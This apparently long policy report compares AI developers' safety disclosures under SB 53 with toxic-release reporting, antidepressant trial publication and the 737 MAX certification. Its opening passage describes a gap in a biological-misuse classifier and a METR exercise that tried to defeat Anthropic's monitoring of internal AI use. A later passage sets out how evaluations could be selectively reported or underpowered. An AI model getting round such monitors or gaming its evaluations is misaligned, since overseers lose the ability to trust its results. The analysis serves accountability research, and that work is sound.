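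That conclusion is plausible, but the search could have missed an attacker working as a red-teamer. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that red-teaming was a likely way in. That person's conversations would have been among the 378 that Anthropic attributed to red-teaming. If staff drew their sample of 30 from those and found no misuse, they still could not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that up to 34 of the 378 were misuse. The search also relied on Sonnet 5 to detect dangerous conversations, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the transcripts.

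### Would an outsider have noticed?

The disclosure is good evidence that a company will sometimes report its own failures. SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report this failure as a critical incident, because nobody is known to have been harmed. Anthropic still published the numbers, the cause and the correction to its earlier rating, partly, it said, to prompt other developers to look for the same problem. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have withheld. His good opinion still depends on the company not leaving out the worst.

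For eleven months, however, Anthropic didn't know about the gap, so it could not have disclosed it. Even an honest company can report only the problems it looks for and finds. Anthropic concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". One reason to take that seriously is that, according to the same report, filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of the training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

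Outsiders with ordinary access had even less chance of noticing the problem. Someone testing Claude through a normal account would have found the filter working, and the published documents contained no contradictions. The contractors had a better chance because some may have received answers that the filter should have blocked. But they would have needed to know that Anthropic intended the filter to run on their platform, and most had no reason to ask.

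An auditor could have found the gap by asking for the number of flags on each platform. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless exchange in every 100,000, it should have produced about 1,330 flags over 133 million exchanges, even if every contractor was innocent. A count of zero would have been suspicious, and the auditor could have checked it without a biologist or access to the classifier's secret design. But the auditor would have had to include the contractor platforms, which Anthropic overlooked when it assessed its own risks.

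Even a reviewer with access may look in the wrong place. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use. According to ai.rud.is, the exercise revealed several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic said none was as severe as those it already knew about. The exercise did not cover the biological classifiers, which stayed off for the contractors until April.

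## Chemical plants: the US Toxics Release Inventory

Companies have published reports on catastrophic AI risk for only a few years, too short a time to show whether publication changes their behavior. American factories have had to report their toxic pollution to the public since 1988, and hardly anyone checks their figures against measurements. The Toxics Release Inventory is therefore the longest test of what mandatory reporting can achieve with little checking.

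### A last-minute addition after Bhopal

On 4 December 1984, a cloud of methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people that night. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious release the following year. Congress responded in 1986 by passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, according to *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

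Much of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act dealt with preparing for emergencies. But one section required manufacturers to report the toxic chemicals they released in ordinary operation, most of them legally, and required EPA to publish the figures. In *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, Graham and Miller (2001) describe this section as a last-minute addition that interested neither EPA nor most environmental groups. Publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by strict penalties, and the Act did not require any plant to release less.

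More than 19,000 plants sent in over 74,000 forms for the first deadline, 1 July 1988, according to EPA (2015). In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman had estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies had dismissed the figure as paranoia. The companies' own reports, which nobody was checking, added up to 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times his estimate, though that total included some chemicals that EPA later took off the list.

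Today a plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles enough of a listed chemical. The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical the plant makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses otherwise, for example as a cleaning solvent. The threshold is much lower for some persistent chemicals, down to a tenth of a gram for dioxins. The list has 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories. For each one it handles above the threshold, the plant files a form stating how much it released to air, water and land, and how much it recycled, treated or burned for energy.

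### How a plant arrives at its figures

The law does not require a plant to measure anything. A plant that already has good measurements must use them. Otherwise, it makes what EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process* calls "reasonable estimates". One method is to multiply the plant's activity by a published average, such as the amount that typically leaks from a valve in a year. Another is a mass balance, in which the plant subtracts the amount of a chemical that leaves in its products from the amount it bought, and assumes the rest escaped or became waste.

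In a mass balance, a small measurement error can cause a large error in the reported release. Suppose a plant buys 1,000,000 pounds of a solvent and calculates that 990,000 pounds left in its products, so it reports a release of 10,000 pounds. If the products actually contained 1 per cent less, or 980,100 pounds, the release was 19,900 pounds, almost twice the reported figure. EPA's *Data Quality Program*, an appendix to its 1994 figures, warned that estimates of leaks into the air could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, particularly when the release was a small share of the amount the plant processed.

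A senior manager must certify that the figures are reasonable estimates. EPA's reporting software then flags likely mistakes, and its staff contact some plants whose figures look odd, for example because they changed sharply or stayed identical from one year to the next. These checks will catch a misplaced decimal point, but a false figure that looks plausible will probably pass.

Audits are rare. EPA audited 156 plants on their figures for 1987, fewer than 1 per cent of those that had reported. The auditors judged how well each plant had used its data and calculation methods, but took no measurements of their own. The plants' combined reported releases were 2 per cent too low, but about 15 per cent of the individual estimates above zero were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out in the total, but people living near a plant with a badly wrong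 estimate would still have been misled.

EPA visited 90 plants to check the next year's figures, and in 1995 it made about 70 inspections that looked at data quality as well as failures to report. More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2024, according to EPA (2025), so visiting them all at the 1995 rate would take about 300 years.

EPA can more easily find out whether a plant has filed at all, because it can compare its lists with those of other programmes. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2017) noted that when EPA did this for 2011 to 2015, only 4 per cent of the suspected non-filers had failed to report. The comparison would miss a plant on neither list, but it suggests that most plants required to file do so.

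When a plant sends chemicals to a public sewage works, EPA supplies standard percentages for how much the works will destroy and how much will escape. The plant can replace these with its own percentages without showing any evidence for them. *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2020) found that such changes lowered the releases plants reported for certain transfers by about 3.4 million pounds, or 19 per cent, between 2014 and 2017. That amount was tiny compared with total releases of nearly 4 billion pounds a year, and some of the changes were probably right, since plants may well know more about their waste than EPA does. But EPA had no way to tell which changes were justified, and it agreed to introduce controls.

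### The evidence that publication changed behaviour

Reported releases fell by 46 per cent between 1988 and 1999. Publicity is a plausible cause, and the best evidence for it comes from the stock market.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied the reaction when EPA first published the figures in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with high figures. To measure how investors reacted that day, the paper used an event study, which estimates how a company's shares would have moved given the movement of the whole market and treats any difference from that estimate as the effect of the news. Shares of companies in the inventory did significantly worse than expected, and the companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. That loss is small for a large manufacturer, but it shows that investors learned something from numbers the companies themselves had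 supplied. The companies filled in those first forms before anyone knew what a bad figure would cost them, so later figures may deserve less trust.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, then followed the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most. These companies later cut their emissions more than others in the same industries. This fits the theory that a report can discipline a company if its readers can punish the company. However, the cuts come from the companies' own later reports, and a company whose shares have just fallen over its reported emissions has a reason to understate them as well as reduce them. Some of the improvement could also be chance. If investors reacted to an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have looked better anyway.

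The timing of the overall fall also suggests that publicity contributed to it. Releases dropped by 37 per cent in the first five years but by only 10 per cent in the next five. Graham and Miller explain that newspapers and campaigners listed the top polluters, and executives wanted to be off the list by the following year. They therefore chose quick measures first, such as new cleaning procedures or a different chemical, which left only slower and more expensive ones for later.

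Other factors also reduced reported releases, however. The Clean Air Act of 1990 placed new limits on toxic air pollution, and a few large plants strongly affected the totals. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 per cent of the fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, one had cut production because of weak demand, and one had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with EPA. The trend also varied widely by industry, with chemical manufacturers reporting 56 per cent less in 1999 than in 1988 and food and drink companies reporting 62 per cent more.

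The effects of publicity and regulation are hard to separate because the inventory helped bring about the regulation. Graham and Miller count the Clean Air Act among the measures that gained support from the inventory's first totals. No group of similar plants stayed exempt for comparison, so nobody knows how much releases would have fallen without the inventory.

Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008) found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that where states only distributed the data, plants released fewer pounds of chemicals but the risk to health hardly changed, whereas health risks fell significantly where states also processed the data. A total in pounds counts a mild chemical the same as a potent carcinogen, so a plant can improve its ranking by cutting the chemicals it releases in the largest amounts, or by switching to one that isn't on the inventory's list.

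Private groups can do this processing too. In 1998, when the data had been public for nine years, the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could type in their zip code and see local polluters ranked by volume or toxicity. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned his members that they would have to make further cuts.

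### Falls that happened only on paper

Reported releases can fall even when a plant pollutes as much as before. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, telephoned plants to ask what caused their reductions. According to Graham and Miller's summary, half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 came only from changes in how plants reported it. Plants have to report "on-site recycling" but not "in-process recovery", so a plant might call a process the first one year and the second the next. EPA's instructions did not define "in-process recovery", so the plant could choose which term to use.

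That finding covers all waste over three years, so it does not mean that half of the 46 per cent fall in releases was false. Reporting changes can also make a company look worse. For 1994, pulp and paper mills adopted new estimating methods that raised some plants' reported methanol emissions tenfold.

Reporting thresholds can also make pollution appear to fall more than it has. For example, a plant might use 10,100 pounds of a solvent one year and release 9,000, then use 9,900 pounds the next year and release 8,800. Its releases have fallen by 200 pounds, but because it now uses less than 10,000 pounds, it can stop reporting, and the public total falls by 9,000. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated from Massachusetts data that this effect could explain up to 40 per cent of the decline in the state's reported releases. Penalties for false reporting would not remove the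 problem, because plants that stop reporting in this way are following the rules.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from EPA's pollution monitors. The monitors did not always show the large falls that plants reported. This doesn't prove that the reports were false, because monitors also pick up pollution from other sources. EPA estimated in 1998 that manufacturers and other large sources produced only 24 per cent of toxic air pollution, and that most of the rest came from vehicles and small businesses. If factories accounted for 24 per cent of the pollution at a monitor and halved their emissions, the reading would fall by only 12 per cent.

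Their second test looked only at the first digit of each number. In many sets of figures that range from tens to millions, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. A quantity has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000, but it needs to grow by only a ninth to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so a larger part of the range begins with 1. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* as

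log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*),

which is 30.1 per cent for 1, 17.6 per cent for 2 and only 4.6 per cent for 9. When people guess or invent figures, they tend to produce a different pattern, perhaps with too many round numbers such as 500.

De Marchi and Hamilton expected the reports on a chemical to follow this pattern if the first digits of the monitor readings also became steadily rarer from 1 to 9. The reports on lead and nitric acid did not follow it, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test cannot identify which plants were at fault or distinguish a deliberate falsehood from a careless guess. It would also miss a plant that calculated its figures carefully and then halved them all, because this leaves the pattern of first digits unchanged.

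The reports on lead may have become more accurate since then. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), Zahren, Iverson and colleagues applied Benford's law to lead reports around a regulatory change and called the improvement a puzzle.

More recent work has used better instruments. In 2023 a team from Johns Hopkins University drove a mobile laboratory through the petrochemical corridor of south-eastern Louisiana and measured more ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, than EPA's models had predicted. Those models start from emissions that plants report, so either the plants must have reported too little or the models must have underestimated the concentrations. Measuring at the plant's boundary leaves less doubt. A separate 2015 rule requires oil refineries to monitor benzene at their fences and look for the cause if the annual average is too high.

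### The inventory in 2025 and 2026

The programme has continued and expanded since the change of administration in Washington. In February 2026 EPA added another PFAS, one of a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, bringing the number of listed PFAS to 206, according to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026). The first reports on the new chemical are due in July 2027.

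The same figures can support opposite headlines. On 21 August 2025, EPA announced its latest full analysis, covering 2023, under the title *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025), and Borst (2025) reported it under the headline "Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term". The headlines can both be right, because plants reported 3.35 billion pounds for 2023, about 10 per cent more than for 2021 but 21 per cent less than a decade earlier. Anyone who doubted either headline could look up the yearly totals.

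Other environmental data have become harder to get. EPA's estimates of cancer risk from air pollution, which communities had used for decades to hold polluters accountable, were missing in 2026 (Mulkey, 2026, *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*). If Bae and colleagues are right, losing this kind of analysis could matter more than losing some of the raw figures. EPA also failed to publish companies' greenhouse gas reports for 2024 on the usual schedule, and they became public through a records request (Environmental Integrity Project, *EIP Releases 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program*). Officials could similarly withhold California's summaries of AI safety incidents, but not transparency reports, which AI developers publish themselves.

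EPA can fine plants that fail to report or report badly, but the fines are modest. A forging company in Illinois settled for $120,000 in 2024. The newest case on EPA's page *TRI Compliance and Enforcement*, as updated in July 2025, was from September 2024, although EPA does not announce every case.

### Pounds of solvent and the risk of catastrophe

The inventory worked as well as it did partly because every plant fills in the same form, in the same units, every year. Scorecard could rank thousands of plants because a pound of benzene is the same in Texas as in Ohio. SB 53 has no common form. Each developer chooses its tests and can change them, as Google did between its two cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can't easily compare companies or follow one company over time.

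AI developers could report some facts on such a form. Anthropic counted the exchanges its contractors had without the biological filter, and a developer could also count how often it loses control of its agents during testing. If every large developer had to publish figures like these each year, a bad figure might embarrass a developer as the first inventory embarrassed manufacturers. But developers, like manufacturers, could also improve their figures only on paper. If the law did not define "loss of control" precisely, a developer could leave out an incident by deciding that the agent had only behaved unexpectedly.

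Nobody can count the risk of a catastrophe the way an inspector could, in principle, have measured a plant's release of 10,000 pounds. The release has already happened, whereas a developer that calls its risk "low" is judging something that has never happened and may never happen. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The first has a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second has a 90 per cent chance. If neither causes a catastrophe in that time, readers will still have little reason to think that one is safer than the other.

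Errors are also more serious because there are so few frontier developers. EPA's first total was nearly right despite many bad estimates because thousands of mistakes cancelled out. One AI developer's badly wrong report may concern the very model that causes the harm, and a competitor's accurate report would not offset it. The digit test would not help either, because it needs a large set of numbers.

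A chemical plant's neighbours can put a monitor on their own side of the fence without asking permission. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model that is on sale to the public, but they have no comparable way to measure what a developer does internally.

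## Drug trials: published results against the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to show its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), regardless of what it publishes in medical journals. Researchers can therefore compare published trials with the FDA's files and count how often the two disagree, whereas the EPA has no comparable file on factories.

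### What FDA sees and journal readers don't

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain how the FDA's files differ from published results in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application. It also submits a protocol, which sets out in advance how the researchers will collect and analyse the data. The protocol names a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the trial succeeded. When the company applies for approval, it must report the results using the protocol's methods and hand over the raw data. The FDA's statisticians run their own analyses of that data, while journal readers normally have only the article.

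The protocol matters because even a useless drug can look effective if the company can choose which measurement to report after seeing the results. Suppose the drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work on any one measurement. If the researchers take ten independent measurements, the chance that at least one looks favourable is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because measurements on the same patients tend to be correlated. If the company has to name one measurement in advance, the chance stays at 5 per cent.

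### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues examined 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They found 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, in the FDA's reviews. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of the reviews that other researchers had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They then searched for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the company whether one existed, eventually by certified letter.

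FDA had judged some trials "questionable", mostly because the primary outcome showed no significant benefit but several lesser ones did.

| How the trial appeared in a journal | FDA: positive | FDA: questionable | FDA: negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| In agreement with FDA | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| As positive, contrary to FDA | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Not at all | 1 | 6 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 appeared positive, or 94 per cent. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51 per cent. The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgement presented a favourable result in place of the disappointing primary outcome. Two of them mentioned the primary result further down, and nine omitted it.

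The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues measured this with the effect size, the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the typical spread among patients. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals, 32 per cent higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published effect size was larger for all 12 drugs, by 11 to 69 per cent.

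Unpublished trials account for more of this difference than the way journals presented the published ones. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone average 0.37, so omitting the unpublished trials raised the effect size by about 0.06, and the journals' presentation added about 0.04.

Each drug beat placebo when the researchers combined its trials, so doctors overestimated a real benefit. The study can't show who was to blame, since some companies may have submitted articles that editors rejected. It probably overstates the number of unpublished trials a little, because it excluded articles that covered several trials.

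Doctors could not have corrected the error by reading the journals more carefully. Statisticians have devised many tests for selective reporting, but according to Turner and colleagues, none reliably detects it or rules it out. The FDA had the negative trials when it approved the drugs. Its review protected the approval decision from selective reporting, but did much less to help doctors who later relied on the journals to choose between the approved drugs.

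### Had reporting improved by 2013?

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, in an update also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Journals accurately reported 7 of the other 15, or 47 per cent. The update gives the corresponding figure for the older drugs as 11 per cent, although the 2008 counts give 8 per cent.

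Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, were published only in a combined article, which reached a significant result because it used a different method from the primary analysis to account for patients who dropped out. The disappointing results of the separate trials start on the fifth page of the article's results section.

The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared in a second analysis limited to doses that FDA had unambiguously approved. That result is less reassuring because FDA approves the doses that do well in trials, so the analysis leaves out much of the data a company would have reason to hide.

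Reporting had probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain because there were so few trials. All eight badly reported trials concerned two drugs, desvenlafaxine and vilazodone. For the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, the journal results matched the FDA's on every trial.

Drug companies had come under new pressure in the meantime. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, Congress required registration in 2007, and antidepressant makers faced lawsuits and bad publicity. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement but accept that much of it might have happened without them.

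### The duty to post results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 also requires a trial's sponsor, the organisation in charge of it, to post the results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, even if no journal publishes them. The duty excludes the earliest-phase trials but applies whether or not the product reaches the market, as National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes. People disagreed about which trials the Act covered until a detailed rule took effect in 2017, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

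*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted 40.9 per cent of the results on time and 63.8 per cent in total, leaving 1,523 trials unreported. Companies met the deadline more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. US government trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4 per cent.

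DeVito and colleagues could identify trials with overdue results without FDA's private files, because each trial has a public entry with a completion date that a computer program can check. Sponsors enter the dates themselves, but the law holds them to those dates, even if the dates are wrong. The researchers turned their program into a website that names each late sponsor. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* was still tracking late sponsors in November 2026.

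If a sponsor ignores a formal notice for 30 days, the FDA can fine it up to $10,000 a day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. After another hundred days, the sponsor could owe $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. They found no record of any fine, and they think the lack of enforcement probably explains the poor compliance.

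Sponsors posted nearly two-thirds of the results even though FDA had never fined anyone. A clear legal duty seems to have some effect by itself, particularly on large organisations that run many trials and have staff to track deadlines.

### Letters instead of fines

The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, over a trial of a cancer drug the company had abandoned. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* (April 2026) reports that the results had been available behind a paywall since 2019 but appeared on the government's website only after the FDA threatened a penalty. In 2022 the FDA sent Ocugen a similar warning about an eye drug that had failed its main test, and Ocugen posted the results within the 30 days allowed.

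The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) describes these notices as "highly successful in yielding compliance". It petitioned the FDA to send more of them and to impose fines. The FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, known as pre-notices, but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

Few sponsors have received a formal notice. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. On 30 March 2026 FDA took the milder step of sending reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Its internal review had found no posted results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that the law probably covers. The share missing in 2019 was 36 per cent, but the two figures may not be comparable because, as the law firm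 King & Spalding points out, FDA did not disclose the period it examined.

The FDA collected no fines in 2025 and still had not collected one by April 2026. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

Sponsors seem to do better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. When the agency approves a drug, it may require further research or accept a company's commitment to do it. The professional society RAPS reported in July 2026 that companies had completed this research for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published most of the results (*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*).

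### The same two failures in AI reports

The antidepressant articles are a case of selective reporting, in which a company or journal chooses what to publish and is more likely to choose favourable results. An overdue entry on ClinicalTrials.gov is a case of non-reporting, in which the sponsor doesn't supply something the law requires. Outsiders can detect non-reporting if they know what should be there, as the Midas Project did when it noticed that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing, but they can rarely detect selective reporting without the company's files.

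Non-reporting is also easier to correct. Acceleron and Ocugen responded to a letter, and an AI developer might do the same if an official named the missing item and set a deadline.

A developer could report selectively by running 30 tests for dangerous abilities and publishing only the 20 most reassuring scores. Or, much as in the 11 articles, it might plan to judge the model on its best result in ten attempts and then publish the average. Under SB 53, no official receives the test plans and raw scores before a release, whereas the FDA receives both for drugs, so nobody can count how many system cards are inconsistent with the underlying results. The closest thing to such a check is METR's comparison of Anthropic's private and public risk reports, and in that one case the public wording was more reassuring.

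A developer may also have the opposite incentive from a drug company when it designs a test. A drug company needs an experiment large enough to show a benefit, whereas a developer testing for danger usually hopes to find nothing, which is more likely if the experiment is small. Suppose 20 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task unaided and 40 per cent can do it with a model's help. An experiment with 20 people in each group has less than a 30 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, compared with more than 80 per cent for one with 100 in each group. The developer could truthfully report "no significant effect" from the small experiment, even though the model doubles the success rate.

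Drug trials also have agreed measurements and statistics, which most AI evaluations lack. Turner and colleagues could classify each antidepressant trial because its protocol defined success and the FDA had ruled on the result. AI developers each choose their own tests, so anyone repeating the antidepressant study on system cards would first have to decide what counts as a bad result.

### What pre-registering AI evaluations would involve

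Developers already decide a few things in advance, such as the CoBench score at which Anthropic thinks a model could replace its research staff. But Anthropic has changed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons between reports. A drug company that changed its primary outcome mid-trial would have to explain the change to the FDA, which has the original protocol.

To pre-register its evaluations properly, a developer would have to write down before testing:

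- the exact version of the model, and which later changes would require a new test
- every planned test, including whether the safeguards are on, which tools the model has and how many attempts it gets
- the number of questions or human participants, and how the testers will score the results
- the result that would lead the developer to conclude that the model had crossed a threshold.

It would then report the outcome of every test on the list and explain any departure from the plan. It could still add tests, since nobody can foresee every danger, but would have to label them as additions.

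Parts of the plan might have to stay secret, because a published test question could help an attacker or end up in the next model's training data. The developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. An auditor who later received the plan could recalculate the code to check whether anyone had changed the text. But a developer could prepare several plans, publish a code for each, and later reveal only the plan that suited the results. A register would have to accept only one plan per model or require the developer to reveal them all.

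Some journals go further with Registered Reports. They review the plan and provisionally agree to publish the article before anyone has results, so a disappointing outcome doesn't count against it. More than 300 journals offered this format by 2021, though the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it. An outside evaluator could similarly agree with an AI developer to publish whatever it found, without giving the developer a veto like the one Anthropic had over one of METR's August reviews.

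Checking that a plan was registered before testing began would be harder than in medicine. A drug trial takes months and needs hospitals and patients, so a company would struggle to run one in secret before registering it. A developer can run many automated tests in an afternoon, then register a plan containing the tests the model did well on. To catch this, an auditor would need the developer's complete log of test runs, including those on earlier versions of the model.

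## Aircraft: the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX

A new airliner, like a new drug, needs official approval in the United States, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse or later withdraw. But manufacturers give their safety assessments to the FAA in confidence, so passengers and airlines have to trust the FAA's check. That check failed on the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before the FAA grounded the plane.

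Two investigations reconstructed what happened. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities produced the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), and spent two weeks examining documents held by Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and is much harsher on both Boeing and the FAA.

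### How an airliner gets its certificate

A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to the same design. It agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and then has to show that the design meets them. Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, so it needed only an amended certificate. For an amended certificate, the manufacturer reassesses whatever it changes and whatever those changes affect, and the rest of the design keeps its earlier approval.

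Engineers list the ways each system could fail and put each failure in a hazard class:

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest tolerated probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | A clear loss of safety margin, or much more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
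| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

In the system safety assessment, engineers then work out what could cause each failure and whether it is rare enough. A high severity rating requires the manufacturer to add protection, such as a second sensor, so an engineer who rates a failure too low also weakens the design. Finally, someone must confirm that the system complies with the rules.

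### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The person who makes a finding for the FAA is often an employee of the manufacturer. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected Boeing staff make findings on its behalf. Boeing pays these delegates, but they have a duty to represent the FAA. In 2019 Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated.

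The Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with enough oversight. Most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them access to expertise they lack. On the MAX, the FAA first delegated the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the certification plans, and later delegated more. It originally kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, but eventually delegated those too.

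Delegates had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of complaining about it. Boeing's procedures also called for delegates to try to settle concerns inside the company first.

### The claim that pilots would react in four seconds

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor on the fuselage showed the nose pointing too far above the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one.

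Boeing's safety case depended on the claim that pilots would correct a mistaken MCAS activation in time. Boeing allowed them one second to notice and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it, and a NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. According to the House committee, at least four delegates knew about the response time, but there is no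 evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

The probabilities were also weaker than they looked. Boeing rated one MCAS failure "hazardous", so it could tolerate a probability of only 1 in 10 million. It assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the unusual flight conditions where the failure mattered. The system itself could then fail as often as

10<sup>−7</sup> / 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−4</sup>,

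or once in 10,000. The international team objected that the 1 in 1,000 was a figure for choosing flight tests. The calculation also treats the two events as independent, but a faulty sensor can make MCAS behave as if the aircraft were in those unusual conditions when it is climbing normally. A probability of 1 in 10 million seems much more rigorous than a developer's "low", but it was only as good as these assumptions.

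### MCAS grows, and the assessment stays the same

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, when the wings start to lose lift. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds. A single activation could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 before. At 0.27 degrees a second, the full movement takes just over nine seconds, so a pilot who reacted as slowly as the one in the simulator would face all of it.

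Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements. Boeing did not redo it after Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case. It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's balance each time.

Hours after the redesign won approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million for each MAX delivered, or $200 million for the airline's firm orders.

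Boeing denies that it hid MCAS, and says its staff repeatedly described it to regulators by name as a new system. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS, but argues that Boeing played it down. In 2013 employees worried that stressing its novelty could mean "a greater certification and training impact", so they decided to present it externally as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and a delegate agreed.

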